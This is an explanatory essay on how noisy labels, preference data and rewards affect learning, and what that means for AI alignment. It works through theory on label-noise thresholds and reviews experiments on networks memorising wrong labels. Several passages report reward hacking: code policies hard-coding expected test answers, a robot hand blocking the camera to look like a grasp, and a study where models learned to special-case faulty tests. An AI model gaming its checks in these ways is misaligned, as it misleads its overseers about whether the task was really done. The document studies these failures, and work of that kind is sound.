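# Noisy Labels, Noisy Rewards and How Exact an Alignment Objective Must Be

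## Why noisy training data bears on alignment

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples come with training signals, which indicate what counts as right. A training signal might be a label on a photograph, a person's choice between two answers, or a score for a finished task. Training signals nearly always contain errors, because people make mistakes when labeling and scoring programs have bugs, but neural networks can tolerate a surprising number of these errors.

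AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for learning. Wrong labels are one source of that gap. If a network can learn a task from labels that are mostly wrong, perhaps an AI system can learn good conduct from a signal that captures it only roughly. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how the learning works.

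### Labels, comparisons and rewards

The simplest case is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses pictures of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable parameters that turns these numbers into a prediction, usually the probability p that the picture shows a cat. Someone labels a set of training pictures, and a loss function measures how badly the predictions fit those labels. The common cross-entropy loss is −log p when the label is "cat" and −log(1 − p) when it is "dog". Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. Developers then test the classifier on pictures kept out of training to see whether it has learned a rule that works on new pictures or has only memorised the training labels.

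Suppose an annotator hits the wrong key and marks a dog as a cat. In a standard classifier, each example pushes the cat score by the label (1 for cat, 0 for dog) minus the probability the classifier gives to cat. If that probability is 0.1, the right label would have pushed the score down by 0.1, and the wrong one pushes it up by 0.9. A single slip can therefore outweigh several correct labels. But slips that fall on dogs at random have no feature in common, and the correctly labelled dogs keep pushing the score down. If an annotator instead believes that all white cats are dogs, the errors all push the same way on the same kind of picture, and the classifier learns the annotator's belief. If the same annotator also labelled the test pictures, testing won't reveal the error.

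Much of what people want from a language model has no correct label. Nobody can write down the one right summary of an article, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, with the comparisons as labels. The usual formula, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry model. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

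P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula therefore allows for some noise, because an output that trails by one point should still win 27 comparisons in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding five points to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a reward model's score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

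One likely kind of error is a mistake that raters share. The discussion under Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which raters prefer answers with detailed citations, whether or not the citations are real, because these answers sound good and checking citations takes time. A reward model that gives points for citations would then predict the raters' choices well on new comparisons, so the error would be hard to notice from the model's accuracy.

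Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good output. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible outputs. It produces some outputs, and a reward model or a verifier (a program or model that marks an output right or wrong) scores them. The learning algorithm then makes the outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose a policy writes programs and a verifier runs them against a fixed list of tests. Of the programs, 10% are correct, 88% fail, and 2% are fakes that pass only because they contain the expected test answers. A pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.12. Correct programs and fakes both score 0.88 above the average, so the algorithm gives each fake as much credit as each correct program. The policy also generates its own training data, whereas a classifier has no influence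 over which pictures come next. After the update, fakes are more common, so the verifier makes its mistake more often.

In the same discussion, Davis describes a similar result from an experiment with a robot hand. People compared samples of the robot's behaviour, the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score better on that function. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

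### Specification error and outer alignment

The mistaken keypress, the belief about white cats, the unchecked citations and the typed-in test answers are all specification errors, meaning differences between what the training signal rewards and what its designers intend. The term is deliberately broad and covers errors regardless of how much harm they do.

Outer alignment means that the training objective expresses what the designers want. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls the training objective the "base objective". The paper describes the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. When a trained model pursues an objective of its own, inner alignment is the separate question of whether that objective matches the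 base objective.

The use of "outer alignment" has since drifted. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) describes it as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where nobody can obtain the true answer to check against. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that developers had not really encountered this problem yet, because people could still review what the models did. The ability to review also matters for noise. Developers can correct errors that a careful reviewer is able to recognize, so the worrying errors are those that reviewers would make again.

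Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022) frames outer alignment as a question of data quality, which is the most useful framing for judging noisy signals. Errors in the data become a problem when they cause an unaligned policy to be preferred. For reinforcement learning, Hilton defines outer alignment to mean that some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training tasks than any unaligned policy. This condition concerns how policies rank, so it can hold even if many individual rewards are wrong.

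A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can still rank policies worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a verifier reverses 30% of its verdicts at random. A policy that gets 95% of tasks right then earns an average reward of 0.68, and one that gets 90% right earns 0.66, so the better policy still scores higher. Now suppose a second verifier's only mistake is to accept convincing fakes, and 5% of the tasks are too hard to solve. A policy that solves the rest and admits it can't solve the hard ones earns 0.95, while one that solves the same tasks and fakes the hard ones earns 1.00. This verifier is wrong on at most 5% of tasks, but it ranks the faking policy above the honest one.

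One reader objected to Hilton that calling outer alignment a data quality problem is like calling it a cosmic ray problem, since the right cosmic rays hitting the processor would also solve it. The reader argued that perfect data would solve the problem but nobody can get it, so a real solution has to work with data of the quality people can obtain. Hilton replied that people must carry out even a scheme that is perfect in theory, and they may do it badly. On either view, it is useful to know how much error a training signal can contain and still work.

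### Whether an exact objective is necessary, and whether it is enough

Whether an aligned system needs an exact training objective is a separate question from whether an exact objective would be enough, and the evidence on the two is quite different. In *Misaligned by Design*, for instance, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call aligned objectives "almost certainly necessary" but doubt that they are sufficient.

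In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes that an alignment objective must be exact. Turner starts from a common approach: write an objective that captures what people want very closely, then train an AI to care only about that objective. Such an AI would aim for high grades, so it would have a motive to look for plans that the grading procedure overrates. Turner is confident that such plans exist because the space of possible plans is enormous. The approach therefore needs a grader that never fails under determined search, and no one has produced one for any real-world task.

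Turner argues that rewards strengthen whatever computation inside the network led to the rewarded act, so the loss function need not be read as a statement of the goal. Rewards work like a chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue. On this view, an inexact reward could still produce a system that cares about the right things. The logic seems right, but errors can still do harm, because a mistaken reward strengthens the computation behind a bad act just as readily. How reassuring the argument is depends on what trained networks come to pursue, and on that question the essay relies mostly on conceptual argument and an analogy with how people acquire values.

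Oddly, one of Autor and colleagues' own experiments supports the same side. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared the obvious method, which builds the 99-to-1 ratio into the loss function, with training on an unweighted loss and adjusting the predictions to the ratio afterwards. The second method did better even on the weighted loss, which was about 7% lower on average over five runs. They attribute this to the heavy weighting, which inflates every prediction of pneumonia, so that learning to tell the cases apart reduces the loss only a little further.

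So training on the exact objective did not work best, but the designers still needed that objective because they had to supply the ratio after training. Without this adjustment, an unweighted network did clearly worse than the weighted one.

It is easier to find examples showing that accurate labels and rewards are not sufficient. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. Even with perfect labels, the detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Hubinger and colleagues describe a parallel case for rewards, in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze and every door in training is red. The reward is exactly what the designers want. But "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same score in training, and only a test in a maze with blue doors would reveal which of them the agent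 had learned.

These are thought experiments. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) ran an actual experiment with coding tasks in which some of the tests were incorrect, so a model could "hack" a task by special-casing a bad test. They generated solutions under instructions that encouraged hacking, discarded every solution that hacked, and trained on the rest without the instructions. Hacking still became more common after training. The final answers in the 146 training solutions contained no hacks, but half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests.

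Azarbal and colleagues report that the procedure increased hacking in OpenAI's GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had hacked a great deal before. In every model, though, hacking ended up higher than after standard training on honest solutions. It is also debatable whether the labels were perfect, since they were perfect for the answers but nobody had graded the reasoning.

When a network performs well after training on noisy labels, the task did not require an exact training signal. This result does not show whether an exact signal would be enough for a harder task.

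### The puzzle

The most quoted version of the inference from noise to alignment appears in Davis's dialogue between Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia, who keeps pointing to what current methods achieve. Doomimir argues that human raters make mistakes, so training on their ratings favours systems that model the rating process and aim for high ratings over systems that adopt the goals people hoped to convey. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but cannot reconcile it with an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Networks learned to read the digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong label. Extrapolating to future AI systems, Simplicia asks why biased human ratings should not produce "a small performance reduction,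 rather than ... death".

To answer this, we need to know how often the training signal is wrong, what its errors depend on, and how hard the learner optimizes. The error rate is the easiest of these to measure, and the digit experiment varies it directly. But it can mislead when some errors do more harm than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine two self-driving models trained to imitate people, one slightly better on wide, empty roads and the other much safer when a hazard appears. Because hazards are so rare, the first model may get the better average score.

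The chance of a random error depends only on the true label or the true quality of the output. An error is systematic if its chance also depends on some other feature of the input or output, which a model can learn to recognize. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs instead of halting. The stop sign is a recognizable feature, so a model that imitates these drivers can learn to roll through stop signs too.

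Optimization pressure is how hard training or selection searches for outputs that score well. It matters because an error in the signal has no effect until some output triggers it. A policy that tries a million variants of a program will probably produce a fake one that the verifier mistakenly rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also expect more capable models to exploit subtler gaps, for example with sophisticated code that passes every supplied test but fails on an input nobody tried. Hilton warns that errors caused by tasks being too hard for people to evaluate will get worse as models improve. A reward model or set of tests that is good enough for one system could therefore be unsafe for its successor.

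## Kinds of label error and how much of each can be tolerated in theory

Suppose a bank wants a program that reads the handwritten digits on its forms. A clerk labels scanned digits to produce the training data and mislabels some of them. The pattern of these errors often matters more than their number.

Uniform errors affect every image with the same probability, and every wrong digit is equally likely. A clerk whose finger sometimes lands on a random key makes roughly this kind of error. Class-dependent errors depend only on the true digit. A clerk who expects mostly 1s might often type 1 for a 7 but rarely type 7 for a 1. Input-dependent errors depend on how the image looks. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, and an American clerk may take these 1s for 7s while reading other 1s correctly. Adversarial errors come from somebody who wants the program to fail and picks the most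 damaging mistakes.

Uniform and class-dependent errors both count as random, while the misread upstrokes are systematic. Much of the theory deals with two extremes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls them "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, and "adversarial" noise. Real label errors probably fall in between. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues expect label errors to depend on the input, because people make mistakes on ambiguous cases such as a blurry image or a patient with contradictory test results.

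### The threshold for uniform errors

Let K be the number of classes and h the chance that a label is wrong. The correct label then appears with probability 1 − h, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears with probability h/(K − 1). The correct label is the most common one as long as

1 − h > h/(K − 1), which rearranges to h < (K − 1)/K.

With two classes the limit is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. At h = 0.8, an image of a 7 is labeled correctly only 20% of the time, but each of the other nine digits appears less than 9% of the time, so the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other. Oyen and colleagues put the limit at 99.9% for a collection with 1,000 classes.

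The digit experiment that Simplicia cites is within this limit. If the twenty noisy labels for each correct one are spread evenly over all ten digits, two of them are correct by chance. Each group of 21 labels then has three for the correct digit and two for each wrong digit.

A learner still has to find the most common label, and some images are ambiguous even without noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, deal with both points. If an image truly belongs to class k with probability p, its noisy label is k with probability

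q = (1 − h − h/(K − 1)) × p + h/(K − 1).

For ten digits and h = 0.8, this comes to q = p/9 + 0.089. Suppose a scrawl is a 1 with probability 60% and a 7 with probability 40%. Its noisy label is 1 about 15.6% of the time and 7 about 13.3% of the time, so the noise has brought the probabilities closer together, but 1 is still more likely. Below the threshold the order never changes, so a learner that picks the most likely noisy label makes the same choice as one that uses the true probabilities. That choice is Bayes-optimal, meaning no classifier can do better.

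Priebe and colleagues combine this argument with earlier proofs that certain neural networks are consistent, meaning that their estimates of the label probabilities approach the true values as the training data grow. A consistent network therefore approaches Bayes-optimal accuracy for any h below (K − 1)/K, even when h is unknown. The theorem covers some networks with more parameters than training examples, given a suitable training procedure.

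This result assumes unlimited data, though, and it depends on the learner as well as the noise. Priebe and colleagues note that AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, performs very badly under uniform noise when it lacks a consistency guarantee.

### The price in data

How much data a learner needs is a separate question, which Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, answered for two classes. Say the bank only needs to tell 1s from 7s, and compares candidate rules by counting how often each disagrees with the clerk. A rule that misreads a share d of the images disagrees with the label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule is right and the label wrong. Adding the two gives

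d(1 − h) + (1 − d)h = h + d(1 − 2h).

The correct rule disagrees with a share h of the labels. A rule that misclassifies a share d of the images disagrees with more of them, by a margin of d(1 − 2h). At h = 0.45, a rule that misclassifies 10% of the images disagrees with 46% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 45%. The margin is one percentage point, compared with ten if the labels were clean. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. In general, the required sample size grows as 1/(1 − 2h)².

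Angluin and Laird prove that, with N candidate rules, the rule with the fewest disagreements has an error below e with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1 − 2h)²).

The table applies this to 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence.

| Chance of a wrong label (h) | 1/(1 − 2h)² | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,100 |
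| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3,300 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 13,200 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 212,000 |

A moderate rate of random error requires only a modest amount of extra data, and the requirement becomes severe only near 50%. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Laird found a tighter bound. But a lower bound in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) implies that uniform noise hurts any learner at least as much as shrinking its dataset to 1 − 2h times its original size. The error still falls with the square root of the sample size, as it does with clean labels, so collecting more data can make up for this kind of noise.

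The learner can also estimate h, the share of labels that are wrong, from the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules, because the correct rule disagrees with a share h of the labels and every other rule disagrees with more. Angluin and Laird turn this into a procedure that assumes only that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that every image is equally likely to be mislabeled.

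### Class-dependent errors and how to correct for them

A transition matrix describes class-dependent errors. It lists, for each true class, the probability of each label. For the clerk who expects 1s, it might look like this:

| True digit | Label 1 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For all ten digits, the matrix has ten rows and ten columns, and noise is uniform when all the wrong entries are equal. When they are unequal, the number of classes no longer sets the limit. Oyen and colleagues show that if the errors on a class are spread evenly over s wrong labels, the limit is s/(s + 1). If every mislabeled 7 is labeled 1, s is 1 and the limit is 50%, even with ten digits. Suppose the clerk mislabels 60% of the 7s. Enough data will overcome those errors if they are spread evenly over the other nine digits, but if all the mislabeled 7s are labeled 1, the program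 will learn to read 7s as 1s.

Unequal error rates can also do harm below the limit. With the matrix above, an image that is a 7 with probability p gets the label 7 with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). This exceeds one half only if p is above 0.8, so the program will call an image a 1 even when it is 70% likely to be a 7. Priebe and colleagues quote a formula from Gábor Lugosi for the worst case, which for these rates is four times the Bayes-optimal error. This applies to images just below the 80% threshold, where answering 7 would be wrong 20% of the time and answering 1 is wrong 80% of the time. The error does not increase if every image is unmistakably one digit or the other.

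Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, remove this bias by changing the loss function. Write ρ₁ for the chance that a 1 gets the wrong label and ρ₇ for the chance that a 7 does. When the label is 7, the corrected loss for a prediction is

[(1 − ρ₁) × (loss if the answer is 7) − ρ₇ × (loss if the answer is 1)] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₇),

and when the label is 1, the two digits trade places. Suppose the ordinary loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the program reads an image as a 7. With ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₇ = 0.4, the corrected loss is −0.8 if the clerk's label is 7 and 1.2 if it is 1. A true 7 gets those labels 60% and 40% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0. A true 1 gets them 10% and 90% of the time, and the average is 1. These are the losses that perfect labels would have given. On a synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues'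 methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The corrected losses are right only on average, and they vary more as ρ₁ + ρ₇ approaches 1, so the correction needs more data as the noise rises. Van Rooyen and Williamson extend the method to any number of classes, if the transition matrix is known and invertible.

The weakness here is that the learner must know the matrix, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as the bottleneck in practice. Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows both error rates, but in their experiments they tune the rates on held-out data.

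A wrong guess about the noise can be worse than no correction. Van Rooyen and Williamson warn that assuming the wrong kind of noise can reverse the ranking of two predictions. Suppose the bank mixes up the two rates and assumes ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₇ = 0.1. On true 7s, the average corrected loss is then 0.6 for answering 7 and 0.4 for answering 1. Training would push the program toward answering 1, even though 60% of the clerk's labels on those images are right.

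Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels themselves. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) is a recent example. Its method still relies on the assumptions that errors depend only on the true class and that an image of a 7 is more likely to be labeled 7 than an image of any other digit is.

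### Adversarial errors

The tolerable error rate is far smaller when an adversary chooses the errors. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies a model in which each training example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule, can see the learner's internal state, and can supply any image with any label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e once the adversary's share of the examples reaches e/(1 + e).

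A simplified version of their proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose e is 10%, so the critical share is 1/11, and a tenth of the genuine images are 1s with a long upstroke. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are genuine, including 100 long-upstroke 1s labeled 1. The adversary supplies the other 100 examples, which are long-upstroke images labeled 7. The learner therefore sees 100 long-upstroke images labeled 1 and 100 labeled 7.

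In another country, people might write their 7s this way. The genuine labels there would be 7, the adversary would add 100 labels of 1, and the learner would receive exactly the same data. Whichever label the learner chooses, it will misread a tenth of all genuine images in one of the two countries. Even a million examples wouldn't help, because the labels would still be evenly split.

The argument assumes that the learner commits to one answer. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes an algorithm that answers partly at random and so can tolerate slightly more malicious error. In the example, a learner that tossed a coin to decide each long upstroke would have a 5% error in both countries.

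When e is small, 1 + e is close to 1, so the limit is almost e. It is 9.1% for a target error of 10%, and 0.99% for a target of 1%. A bank that wants 99% accuracy must keep the malicious share below 1%. With uniform errors, clearly written digits and enough data, it could reach the same accuracy even if 45% of its two-class labels were wrong.

More data doesn't raise the limit on the share of malicious examples that can be tolerated, and *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed climbs steeply as the share approaches that limit. Kearns and Li show that if the malicious share is below e/4, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with a large enough sample will have an error below e. A small malicious share therefore causes only a small error, though that error can be as large as the share itself.

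The bound is relevant to ordinary data even though few labelling mistakes are deliberate. The adversary in the example only mislabels one recognizable kind of image in the same way every time, and an annotator with a fixed misconception does the same by accident.

### When the most common label is wrong

Suppose long-upstroke 1s make up 10% of the bank's images of 1s and 7s, and the clerk labels 60% of these long-upstroke 1s as 7s. The clerk also mislabels a random 5% of the other images. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%, far below the 50% limit for uniform errors. But the most common label on long-upstroke 1s is 7, so a program that learns the labels well will read all of them as 7s.

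More data makes this worse. Suppose a learner has to decide whether these images are 1s or 7s, and it treats the label errors as random flips with a 40% chance. Each label of 7 multiplies the odds in favour of 7 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each label of 1 divides them by 1.5. After ten images, with six labels of 7 and four of 1, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of 7, which is the wrong answer. After a hundred images in the same proportion, they are about 3,300 to 1, and after a thousand, more than 10^35 to 1. A larger sample reduces uncertainty due to chance, but these errors are not due to chance.

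If the same clerk labels the test images, a program that reads every digit correctly agrees with 89.5% of the labels and one that reads long-upstroke 1s as 7s agrees with 91.5%, so the bank would pick the worse program.

Angluin and Laird give a similar case, in which 10% of the examples are mislabeled 60% of the time and the rest 48% of the time. Fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall, but the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of them and a wrong rule with only 47.2%. Their way of measuring the noise also fails. In the bank example, the lowest disagreement rate would be 8.5%, so the data would look cleaner than they are.

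The damage also depends on where the errors fall. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Oyen and colleagues argue that the most harmful errors fall far from the true boundaries between regions, on images where the correct class is much more likely than any other, and that they all replace the correct label with the second most likely class. Such errors can create a new boundary inside a region that belonged to one class. In simulations with ten clusters of points, these errors significantly reduced a small network's accuracy at noise rates of just 10% and 20%.

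Input-dependent errors are not always so harmful. Oyen and colleagues also tested four methods for handling noisy labels on a standard set of small photographs, with errors based on visual similarity rather than aimed at the worst points. At a 20% noise rate, the methods did at most two percentage points worse than with class-dependent errors. Errors become dangerous when a wrong label is more common than the correct one for some inputs, which cannot be determined from the average error rate.

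Inspecting the labels does not reveal the error either. A second bank could have long-upstroke digits that really are 7s, and a clerk who mislabels 40% of them as 1s. Both banks would then hold the same images with the same proportions of labels, so any calculation on the data would give them the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

The same problem arises in general when errors depend on the input, because every input then has its own transition matrix, which noisy labels alone cannot identify. To work around this, *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar images have similar matrices, and it reports better results than earlier methods on six datasets. The assumption would not help the first bank. If anything, it favours the wrong explanation, because a 40% error rate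 on long upstrokes is closer to the 5% rate elsewhere than a 60% rate is.

Collecting several labels for each image is more promising. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per input are necessary and sufficient to identify that input's matrix. But the proof uses a theorem by Kruskal that determines the matrix only up to swapping the names of the classes. Three independent clerks who each misread 60% of the long-upstroke 1s would produce the same sets of labels as three clerks at the second bank who each misread 40% of the 7s. The bank can tell these cases apart only by assuming that clerks are usually right about these images, which it doesn't know.

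*Label Noise* (2024) proves a lower bound on the resulting loss, measured as the shortfall from the best possible accuracy. If the labels carry too weak a signal on a share s of the inputs, no learning method can guarantee a loss below s × (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, however many examples it has. With two classes and too weak a signal on a tenth of the inputs, the bound is 5%, the same as for tossing a coin on those inputs. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also proves a lower bound, which rises in proportion to the noise level. It finds that minimizing errors on the noisy labels achieves the best possible dependence on that level, so a more sophisticated algorithm can add little in the worst case.

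The bank needs information that doesn't pass through the clerk. It could ask some of the people who filled in the forms what they meant to write, or compare the digits with account numbers it already has on file. A few dozen such checks on digits with long upstrokes would expose the mistake.

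## What networks do with wrong labels: learning past them and memorizing them

The tolerable error rates worked out so far mostly assume an ideal learner with plenty of data, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for an ordinary neural network. When most of its training labels are wrong, a network may learn the right answers nearly as well as the theory allows, or it may memorize every wrong label. The same network can do both in a single training run, so the result depends a good deal on when training stops.

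### Diluting good labels with bad ones

The digit experiment that Simplicia cites comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). The researchers started with image collections that had reliable labels. For each correctly labeled example, they added a fixed number of examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They then trained standard networks without correcting for the noise and tested them on clean labels.

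| Images | Classes | Noisy examples per clean one | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1,000 | 5 | over 70% (top-5) |

Under the top-5 measure, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Larger networks were generally more robust. At 100 to 1 on MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40%, while a four-layer convolutional network stayed at 91%.

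With 20 random labels for each clean one, the correct digit gets three of every 21 labels (14.3%) and each wrong digit gets two (9.5%). At 100 to 1, the correct digit gets 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets 10. About 89% of the labels are then wrong, just under the theoretical limit of 90%.

Rolnick and colleagues kept all 60,000 clean training images in MNIST throughout and added six million noisy ones to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. In most earlier experiments, researchers had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so raising the noise also removed good data. At 100 to 1, that method would have left about 600 clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. A company that has paid for 10,000 labels and finds that half are random is therefore in a worse position than these ratios suggest, because it has lost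 5,000 good labels.

The network also needed many clean examples. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 with 10 noisy examples per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50 per clean one. Including the noisy examples, the training sets held 22,000 and 510,000 images, a 23-fold increase. This is close to the factor of 21.5 that follows from Angluin and Laird's sampling argument, in which the data needed grow with the inverse square of the correct digit's lead over each wrong one. That lead is 1/11 of the labels in the first case and 1/51 in the second. Once the network had enough data, adding more improved its accuracy only slightly.

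Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how networks average over examples. Each training update follows the average push from a small batch, here of 128 images. With 20 random labels for each clean one, a batch contains about six images from the clean set and 122 with random labels. Suppose an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 10%. With clean labels, each example pushes the score of the correct digit up by 0.9 and the score of each wrong digit down by 0.1. With the noisy mixture, the average push is 0.143 − 0.1 = 0.043 for the correct digit and 0.095 − 0.1 = −0.005 for each wrong one. The random labels cancel out on average, so the push keeps the same direction as with clean labels but is 1/21 as strong.

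Within a batch of 128, the cancellation is only rough, so the noise acts like a reduction in batch size. Two further tests support this account. Accuracy under noise improved as the researchers raised the batch size from 32 to 256, and it did not fall with increasing noise when they used a loss function that imitates an infinitely large batch. Smaller update steps also worked better at high noise, as they usually do with small batches.

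Uniform errors are the easiest case, so Rolnick and colleagues also biased the random labels toward particular wrong digits. They kept the ratio at 20 to 1 and raised the share of one wrong digit until it equalled that of the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise and dropped only when the two shares were nearly equal. At an exact tie, the labels provide no information about which of the two digits is correct. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit looked like the correct one.

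Mislabeled images did less harm when they came from outside the task. Photographs from a different collection lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only about half as much, and images of pure static did not lower it noticeably. Wrong labels seem to hurt mainly by contradicting correct labels on similar images.

In all these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended on the true class and not on the particular image, so every error was random in the sense used here. Rolnick and colleagues state this assumption and add that a network trained on noisy labels still needs a test set checked by experts.

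A partial reproduction under the same title, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), found the same trends but lower accuracy. At 50 to 1, most of its networks scored below 60%, compared with the high 80s in the original. Its author found no published code and had to guess many details, including when to stop training. The reproduction's own code also has a reversed comparison in the step meant to keep the best version of each network. These problems make the gap only weak evidence against the original figures.

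### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image a random label, so there was no pattern linking images to labels. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 1.6 million parameters still fitted 100% of the training labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training used the same settings as with real labels and took only slightly longer.

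When they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label. Error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Rolnick's networks, by contrast, seemed to ignore the noise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. Networks can fit random labels without a high training error. If they could in effect represent only fairly simple rules, that would explain their good performance on new images, but their training error on random labels would be high. A limit on what networks can represent therefore cannot be the reason they learn real patterns from real labels.

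The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the researchers arranged the labels differently. Zhang and colleagues gave each image one label and kept it throughout training. They point out that the network begins to fit random labels after several passes through the data, which it can do because the labels are the same each time. In the main experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, each image appeared many times with contradictory labels, so no network could fit them all. At most, a network could memorize how often each label appeared with each image. At 20 to 1 this would not help much, because chance usually makes some wrong digit more common than the correct one on any single image. The network can find the right answer only from what thousands of images of the same digit have in common.

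Repetition is not the whole explanation. Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version with 2,500 clean images that put the noisy labels on new images, and the results were almost identical. The order in which a network learns things explains much of the rest.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then declined as they went on to fit the noise. The researchers also trained a network for a single pass from each of 100 different starting points. On real data, the network classified many images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With noise, images differed much less in how often the network got them right, as one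 would expect if there are few shared patterns to make some images easier than others.

How the labels push on the network may explain this. At first the pushes from random wrong labels largely cancel, while the correctly labeled 7s all push toward the same shape. Once the network has learned the shape, a wrong label pushes much harder than a correct one, as with the dog marked as a cat. Most of the remaining push then comes from the wrong labels, and a large network has enough parameters to fit them one at a time.

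*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measures how closely the predictions of a network trained on MNIST follow the wrong labels, beyond what the true digit can explain. On the training images, this measure rose as the network memorized more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, so what the network had memorized did not generalize. When every training label was wrong, accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, evidently because the network had learned to avoid the true digit.

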